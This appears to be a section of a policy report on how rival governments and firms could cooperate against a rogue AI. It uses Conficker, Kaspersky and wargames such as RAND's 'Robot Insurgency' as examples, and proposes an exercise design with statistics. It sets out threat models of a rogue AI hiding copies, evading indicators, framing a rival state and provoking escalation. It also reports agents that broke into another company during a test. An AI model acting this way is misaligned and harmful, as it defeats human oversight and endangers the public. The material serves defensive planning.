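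Four days after the group's announcement, the worm's author released a version that could receive updates without contacting any of the addresses. Another version, from late February, was due to start generating 50,000 addresses a day on 1 April, spread over more than 100 countries' domains. The group had less than three weeks to prepare. It worked through ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's naming system, to reach the organisations that run those domains. A few replied that blocking the addresses would break their countries' rules, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. But most cooperated, and on 1 April the group blocked every address.

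It made few mistakes, but they had serious consequences. In March it failed to register two or three addresses, which helped the author move nearly a million machines to the new version. That version could pass updates directly from one infected machine to another, and in April somebody used this to install fake antivirus software.

The group did much worse at removing the worm. A year after Conficker appeared, between 5 and 13 million computers still carried its early versions, and one member called the clean-up an "absolute failure". Nobody had publicly identified the worm's author when the study came out. The study relies heavily on interviews with 15 of the group's own members, who had some reason to overstate their successes, so their harsh view of the clean-up is easier to believe.

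Clean-up would matter more with a rogue AI than it did with Conficker. The worm needed instructions from its author and was fairly harmless without them, but a rogue AI can act on its own, so any surviving copy may still be dangerous. The politics were easier in 2009 because no government had to admit that the worm was its own. But the campaign showed that rivals can act on the same list without giving each other access to their networks.

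### Kaspersky and the quarrel over copied models

Relations among the countries in that group have worsened since, and the treatment of Kaspersky is the clearest example. In September 2017 the American government ordered its agencies to remove the firm's software, and in 2024 it banned sales of Kaspersky antivirus products in the United States. Officials feared that Russia could force the firm to use its access to customers' computers for spying. Kaspersky denied helping any government to spy. It moved some customers' data to Switzerland and offered to let outsiders inspect its code, but the 2024 ban went ahead. Inspecting one version of an antivirus program offers little protection against later ones, because the program takes frequent updates from its maker.

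Useful warnings still passed between the two sides. In 2023 Kaspersky found that spies had broken into its employees' iPhones through flaws that nobody had reported. Russia's security service accused Apple of helping American intelligence, which Apple denied. Apple still fixed the flaws and credited Kaspersky's researchers. It didn't have to trust Kaspersky, because its own engineers could check whether the flaws were real. A warning about a rogue AI would likewise be easier to believe if it pointed to something the recipient could check, such as what a particular customer's servers are doing, instead of just saying that the recipient has a rogue AI.

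The current American dispute with China over copying AI models may be harder to work around, because it concerns some of the same records that would reveal a rogue AI. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused Chinese developers of distillation, or training one AI model on another's answers. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in their advisory. They accused Chinese AI companies of sending requests through multiple routes to get around restrictions, "likely with Chinese government awareness". China's foreign ministry called on the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears".

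A rogue AI that used American models through many false accounts could look a lot like one of these campaigns. An American firm that noticed it might close the accounts, blame a Chinese competitor and stop investigating. A Chinese firm that received a list of the accounts might see it as just another accusation. This is an inference, since there seems to be no public case of such a mix-up. Despite the dispute, the two governments agreed later the same month to set up their incident channel.

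### Remedies that need little trust

Rivals can close the gaps in several ways without opening their networks to each other. The first row of the table describes what China did about Conficker, and the measures in the other rows would make such searches more effective.

| Remedy | What a government has to reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each side searches its own networks | Nothing, or only the result | Outsiders can't confirm the result |
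| Rivals share indicators, meaning signs by which others can recognise the rogue AI | Some of what it has noticed | Many signs soon go out of date |
| Rivals act at an agreed time | That it has found copies and is ready to act | Waiting gives the plan time to leak |
| Technical response teams stay in touch | Routine warnings | Governments can cut the teams off |

If each government searches for the AI within its own borders, no one has to decide who may enter whose networks. Gruetzemacher notes that dealing with an AI entrenched in several countries would otherwise require either coordination or violating other nations' sovereignty. But a government's announcement that it has found and deleted a copy is little proof that it has. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes the same problem with court orders to delete AI models. A model can be copied quickly, and further training can make the copy hard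 to recognise, so the court has to rely on the firm's sworn word. A government might also be tempted to keep a captured rogue AI to study or use. Its rivals can at least check from outside whether the AI's activity has stopped, though this check would miss a dormant copy.

Indicators are most useful when the rogue AI would find them hard to change. It can change a server address in minutes, but it can't so easily change its need for chips, the way it pays for them, or the company it pretends to be. Dunmore's tenant claimed to render films but delivered none, which would have been true whatever address it used. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) predicts that an AI in the early stages of seeking power will leave obvious traces in some cases. A more capable one might learn to leave fewer, spread its activity over time, and adopt a cover that looks legitimate. This is a reason to share early signs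 before they seem serious enough to raise through diplomats.

Defenders may miss the large data transfers that copying a model requires. Dubber and Lazar cite four breaches in which hundreds of gigabytes left a network without anyone noticing in time. They expect many networks, especially in poorer countries, to lack a good way to spot such transfers. Richer governments could pay for better monitoring in poorer countries, as long as the host country runs the monitoring and keeps the data.

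Governments that act at an agreed time avoid warning the other copies when they find one. But every government that knows the plan could leak it. Suppose ten governments each have a 2% chance of leaking it on any given day. The plan then has an 82% chance of staying secret for a day, but only a 24% chance for a week. Governments should therefore agree on the procedure in advance and keep the wait to hours or a day or two. If a copy is about to do serious damage, whoever has found it should stop it at once and tell the other defenders.

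Much of this work could go through national computer emergency response teams, which help victims of cyber attacks and exchange technical warnings with teams abroad. The teams of China, Japan and South Korea have had a cooperation agreement since 2011, despite their governments' quarrels. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts agreed that states should not attack each other's response teams or use their own teams to attack others. The teams are useful partners only if governments follow this rule, because foreign teams are unlikely to send warnings to a team that also breaks into networks.

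Politics can still disrupt these contacts. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FIRST, the main international association of such teams, suspended its Russian and Belarusian members. Governments and associations can have good reasons to break off relations, but they could still make an exception for warnings about AI systems that nobody controls, with a named person on each side to receive them.

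### What firms can share

In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Several of them also publish reports on hackers who misuse their models. These arrangements connect firms that already share lawyers, customers and a government, but not OpenAI and Tencent. Yet in 2026 both companies ran agents that did things on other people's websites that nobody had intended. Thorbecke argues for channels that would let American and Chinese companies and researchers exchange safety information directly, without waiting for their governments.

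Laws on both sides can discourage defenders from warning each other. Chinese rules from 2021 require makers of network products to report security flaws to the government within two days, and limit what anyone may tell foreign organisations before a flaw becomes public. That November, Alibaba's cloud division told an American foundation about a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with the division for six months because the division had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. That case may make a Chinese engineer who finds a rogue AI hesitate to warn an American counterpart.

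American firms also have legal worries about working together. Some members of the Conficker group feared that competition law might apply to rivals who cooperated, and that laws against computer crime might hinder defenders more than criminals. The United States passed a law in 2015 to protect companies that share signs of cyber attacks, but Congress let it lapse for several weeks in the autumn of 2025. Logs that would help a foreign firm may also contain customers' personal data, which privacy laws restrict. Firms could remove most of these obstacles by sharing only the signs of an attack. They could also ask regulators to confirm, before an incident, that such sharing is legal.

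Commercial reasons for silence are harder to remove. If Corvo tells Dunmore that someone has stolen its code, Dunmore's salespeople could tell every customer in Belmar that Corvo's product isn't safe. The Conficker group had milder versions of this problem, as companies worried about helping their competitors and members quarrelled over credit in the press. The group resolved the concerns about data, at least, by storing it at Georgia Tech, an American university that most members saw as neutral, and setting rules on who could use it and how. Firms from rival countries would need a host that both governments accept, perhaps in Switzerland or Singapore. A neutral host didn't save Kaspersky, but its customers had to run its software, while members of a sharing scheme would only have to read a list.

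The members should also agree not to use a warning in marketing or in a lawsuit against the firm that sent it. A firm that breaks this rule would lose access to the other members' warnings. That penalty is weak at first, when few firms are sharing, and gets stronger as the shared warnings become more useful. A scheme might therefore start with warnings that embarrass no one, such as the addresses of servers that have attacked several members at once.

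### Whether sharing helps a rival or warns the rogue AI

Security officials have two good reasons to object to sharing indicators with a rival. The indicators show the rival what its opponent can detect, and the rival's hackers could use them to hide better. The indicators could also reach the rogue AI, which would then change its methods.

The danger of helping a rival depends on what the sender includes. Corvo can send Belmar hashes of its stolen files, which let Dunmore recognise exact copies without seeing the code. Hashes won't match if the thief has edited the files, so Corvo might have to describe some of what the code does, which tells Belmar more. Before doing that, Corvo should fix any flaw that the code reveals. Some indicators will still give away a secret method of detection. A government may reasonably withhold those, or pass on only the name of the suspicious customer and let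 the rival's investigators find their own evidence.

The more serious risk is that sharing indicators will warn the rogue AI. Members of the Conficker group suspected that the worm's author might be reading their main mailing list, which had at least 300 people on it by late March 2009. But defenders have to weigh this risk against the low odds of success without the rival. In the ten-country example, defenders who leave out the reluctant country have about a 4% chance of finding every copy. If sharing indicators raises that country's chance from 10% to 70%, the overall chance rises to 27%. Even if a leak to the rogue AI would ruin the whole search, sharing gives better odds unless a leak is more than about 86% likely.

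The calculation changes if the defenders have good reason to think that every copy is in a friendly country. They can then deal with all the copies themselves, so telling a rival beforehand adds a risk and gains nothing. The calculation also leaves out what a rogue AI might do after a warning. It could spread to an eleventh country, or decide that it had little to lose by provoking a quarrel.

Defenders can lower the risk by sharing in stages. They can start with signs that the rogue AI can't easily change, such as the kind of company it pretends to be, and hold back server addresses until shortly before the agreed time. The list should go to a few named people on each side and be kept on machines that no AI system can read.

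A government could also put a different false address in each partner's copy of the list. If the rogue AI reacts to the address that only Belmar received, it has probably read Belmar's copy. Arden should tell Belmar privately, and shouldn't assume that anyone there passed the list on. The rogue AI may have stolen it, and may have reacted to the false address to make Arden stop sharing.

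## Testing the safeguards in exercises

Officials can arrange limits on retaliation, an incident channel and searches for hidden copies of the AI, and still not know whether tired people will use them properly at night. The usual way to find out beforehand is an exercise, in which people play officials in an invented crisis while observers record their decisions. Several groups have run relevant exercises, but none seems to have measured how well players tell a framed rival from a guilty one.

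### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

The most relevant published exercise is RAND's "Robot Insurgency". *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs, held over two months beginning in spring 2025. The 50 players included seven current or former senior American officials, ten current or former government staff and 33 analysts. They played the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security.

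In the first turn, players learned that a huge cyber attack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, players learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading worldwide and taking over factories for unknown reasons.

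The players' first choices depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they saw an act of war and wanted to act forcefully enough to stop China from moving elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help locking down networks. They saw no way to mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, so if they had guessed wrong, they would have lost the partner they needed most.

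Players also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses. This supports the worry that a rogue AI could gain by making delay look dangerous. Some players looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was behind the attacks, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

The participants had no quick way to trace AI agents to an owner or to tell an accident from an attack. They also wanted a back channel to Beijing, set up in advance, and communications that a rogue AI couldn't compromise. They had no plan for shutting down the infected machines without shutting down everything else.

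This list is useful, but it records only what players thought would help. Nobody played China, so the exercise couldn't show whether a back channel would have produced an answer. The organisers also revealed the culprit in the second turn, so the players never had to work it out. RAND has suggested giving some future players the ability to attribute the attack quickly, which would better test whether that ability changes their decisions.

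### Other exercises on AI crises

*Responding to the Unknown*, a simulation by the American think tank Institute for Security and Technology, comes closer to the problem of mixed causes. Players first received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI lab, and then signs of foreign interference.

Another exercise tested a shutdown. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a participant's account of a game in Washington, describes players unplugging a rogue AI's servers in every country and still losing, because locking things down took months and copies of the AI had already escaped. The result partly reflects the designers' assumptions, but it is a reason to keep an exercise going after the players think they have won.

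The 2026 exercises with published details are mostly about people misusing AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals used a fictional government-backed model for cyber attacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the model's risks. A government would have to do the same if a firm's rogue system had attacked a rival.

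The US Army's exercise of 27 April 2026 shows how a scenario can shape the lesson people draw from it. Executives from 14 technology firms considered a war in 2027 in which an adversary's AI attacked Army networks faster than people could respond. Afterwards the Army began considering more autonomy for its defensive agents in wartime, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* (2026). That is reasonable when the attack is real and the enemy is known, as in this scenario. But nothing in the published accounts suggests that any of the evidence was faked, so the players would have seen how human approval slows the response without seeing the mistakes it can prevent.

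### The cyber-nuclear wargames

Most exercises are run only a handful of times. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran theirs with 580 players in 115 teams, so they could treat it almost as an experiment. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear power whose neighbour had seized a disputed region. In a second scenario, the neighbour had invaded and was considering a nuclear strike.

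The researchers randomly gave teams one of four starting positions. Some had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons. Some learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. Others were in both situations, or neither.

| Starting position | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second |
|---|---|---|
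| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Players' confidence in their own cyber weapon was more dangerous than their fear of a rival's. Players whose team was vulnerable to a cyber weapon but had none of its own mostly said that the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. This is mildly reassuring about rivals who fear each other's defender AIs, but less reassuring about a government that thinks its own AI could disable its rival's.

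Fear's one bad effect was that some teams protected themselves by automating nuclear launches or handing the decision to lower-level commanders. One team told those commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the only attack was a successful cyberattack on its command system, so a rogue AI could start a nuclear war by hacking that system.

The teams knew who the aggressor was and had no live opponent, so the game did not test attribution or talks with a rival. There were also only about 29 teams per starting position, so 21% is about six teams.

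### A test with mixed cases

An exercise that tests the safeguards against a frame-up needs random assignment, as in the cyber-nuclear games, and a live rival. Nobody seems to have run the following design, which uses two fictional states, Arden and Belmar.

1. Put a Belmar team and an Arden team in separate rooms, preferably made up of the officers who would do the job in a real crisis. Organisers who know the truth play everyone else, including the rogue AI.
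2. Write the cases in sets of three that open identically, for instance with a break-in at a Belmar data centre from servers in Arden. In one version Arden's government ordered it, in another a runaway system from an Arden firm did it, and in the third a rogue AI staged it.
3. Roll a die to choose the version for each session. Don't tell the players the proportions, and don't set a quota for each version, because players who know the quota can count.
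4. Tell the Arden team only what its government would know. If it ordered the attack, it scores by hiding the fact. If it didn't, it scores by clearing its name.
5. Release evidence at a realistic pace, and let the teams talk over the incident channel. Run Belmar's defender AI on a copy of its network with its real permissions, so that automated retaliation counts too.
6. Stop at a deadline and score the session. Keep the answer back until the players have finished all their cases, or they will start to guess the mix.

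At each stage, the Belmar team should also write down how likely it thinks each explanation is and what evidence would change its mind. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) proposes something similar for exercises on AI-driven information campaigns, along with a count of how often analysts name a culprit too early.

Most of the staged cases should contain a flaw that a careful team could find, like the copied build record in Olympic Destroyer. A few should contain no such flaw, so the best a team can do is stay unsure and hold back.

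Every measure has a way to score well without being any good:

| Measure | How to score it | How to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful retaliation | Share of staged and runaway cases in which Belmar strikes or punishes Arden | Never respond |
| Missed real attacks | Share of ordered attacks that Belmar has not blamed on Arden's government and answered by the deadline | Always blame Arden |
| Time to contact the rival | Minutes from the first alert to a message that describes the incident and asks a question | Send a vague message |
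| Time to a shared account | Minutes until both teams sign the same description of what happened | Sign a wrong one quickly |

The organisers should therefore check the shared account against what actually happened in the exercise. They should leave out any attacks that Arden did order, since a guilty Arden has no reason to sign the account.

### Why the two error rates belong together

Suppose Belmar plays 30 cases, and Arden ordered the attack in ten of them. A team that never responds has no wrongful retaliations in the other 20 but misses all ten of Arden's attacks. A team that always retaliates misses none of them but retaliates wrongly 20 times. A team that decides by coin toss will be wrong about half the time on each measure.

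The two error rates add up to about 100% for all three teams because none of them used the evidence. If a team's wrongful retaliation rate is 5% and its missed attack rate is 30%, the total is only 35%, so the evidence must have helped.

The same comparison shows what a new safeguard has done. If Belmar only demands stronger proof before acting, it will probably retaliate wrongly less often but miss more real attacks. That may be a good trade when a wrongful strike could start a war, but the team hasn't become better at telling the cases apart. Better logs or a working incident channel should lower one error rate without raising the other. The organisers can test this by randomly giving the safeguard to half of the teams.

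### How little a few successes prove

A team that gets through ten staged cases without wrongly retaliating could easily have been lucky. If its true rate of wrongful retaliation were 20%, it would still have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of getting through all ten.

The usual way to express this is to find the highest true rate that would still give a clean run at least 5% of the time. For *n* clean cases, that rate *r* solves (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

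*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Staged cases with no wrongful retaliation | Highest plausible true rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

RAND ran its exercise four times, but to show a failure rate below 5%, a government needs 59 cases without a failure, or 93 cases in total if one fails.

If a third of the sessions are staged cases, collecting 59 staged cases takes about 177 sessions. At two sessions a day, one pair of teams would need 89 days, and six pairs about 15. That is demanding but possible. Comparing two arrangements takes more sessions. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a safeguard cuts wrongful retaliation from 30% to 10%, the organisers need about 60 staged cases with it and 60 without.

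The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. They aren't if one team plays all 59, because the team learns as it goes. If the organisers write six scripts and change only the names, they have closer to six independent cases than 59.

Some parts are much easier to test. Engineers can run a defender AI's rules thousands of times on a simulated network, and weekly unannounced calls to the rival's duty officer give 59 trials in just over a year. AI players could replace people in some sessions, as in the language-model crisis games. But League and Dawson (2026), who want wargames built like scientific experiments and run at scale, argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that AI players need calibrating first.

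A government that can run only ten sessions should use them to look for failures. One wrongful retaliation in ten sessions is too little data to estimate the true rate reliably, but it shows that the arrangement can fail, and the records should show how it happened.

### What an exercise can't reproduce

Exercises are likely to make wrongful retaliation look rarer than it would be in a crisis, because players know they are in a game. They expect a trick, especially if the invitation mentions rogue AI, so they will probably be more suspicious of the evidence than they would be at work. They are also under less pressure to retaliate, since nobody has really died and nobody will lose an election for waiting.

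Surprise drills would help with this, but a drill that reaches real systems could cause a false alarm like the one in November 1979. A surprise drill should run on a separate network, and if it involves the incident channel, every message should carry a test marking that both sides recognise.

Scenarios can also mislead people who read about them. Wilkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* that AI firms have been holding war games about the public reaction to an AI catastrophe. Lawson (2026) objects in *The Day After 2* that news media treat such scenarios as evidence of the threat. The objection is fair and also applies to RAND's exercise, where the players faced a rogue AI only because the designers wrote one into the scenario. Even a good exercise can only show how people respond to a frame-up, not how likely one is.

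Rival governments seldom play themselves in exercises. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a July 2026 game in which American lawmakers responded to simulated Chinese attacks. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), an AI played Russia. A stand-in may answer the incident channel faster than the real government would, or lie more clumsily.

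In at least one exception, an unofficial American-Chinese dialogue, participants played out a case in which the algorithm in one country's weapon killed the other country's pilot by mistake. They quickly saw that in such a tense relationship "nobody's going to believe either side", an official told DefenseScoop (2024). Rivals could run the mixed test in the same way, with invented countries and networks, so that neither side reveals its sensors. Firms such as Corvo and Dunmore could start sooner, since they need only their lawyers' permission.

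The hardest limit to overcome is that people write the cases, so 59 clean results are evidence about similar frame-ups but much weaker evidence about a trick that nobody thought of. OpenAI expected its agents to take the ExploitGym test without internet access, but the agents broke into another company. Organisers can bring in new designers for every round, or ask an AI system in a sealed simulation to find ways to make the two teams quarrel. The second method would probably find better tricks, but it would also produce tested instructions for framing a rival. The case files, and the scores showing which safeguards failed, should stay on paper or on machines with no network connection.
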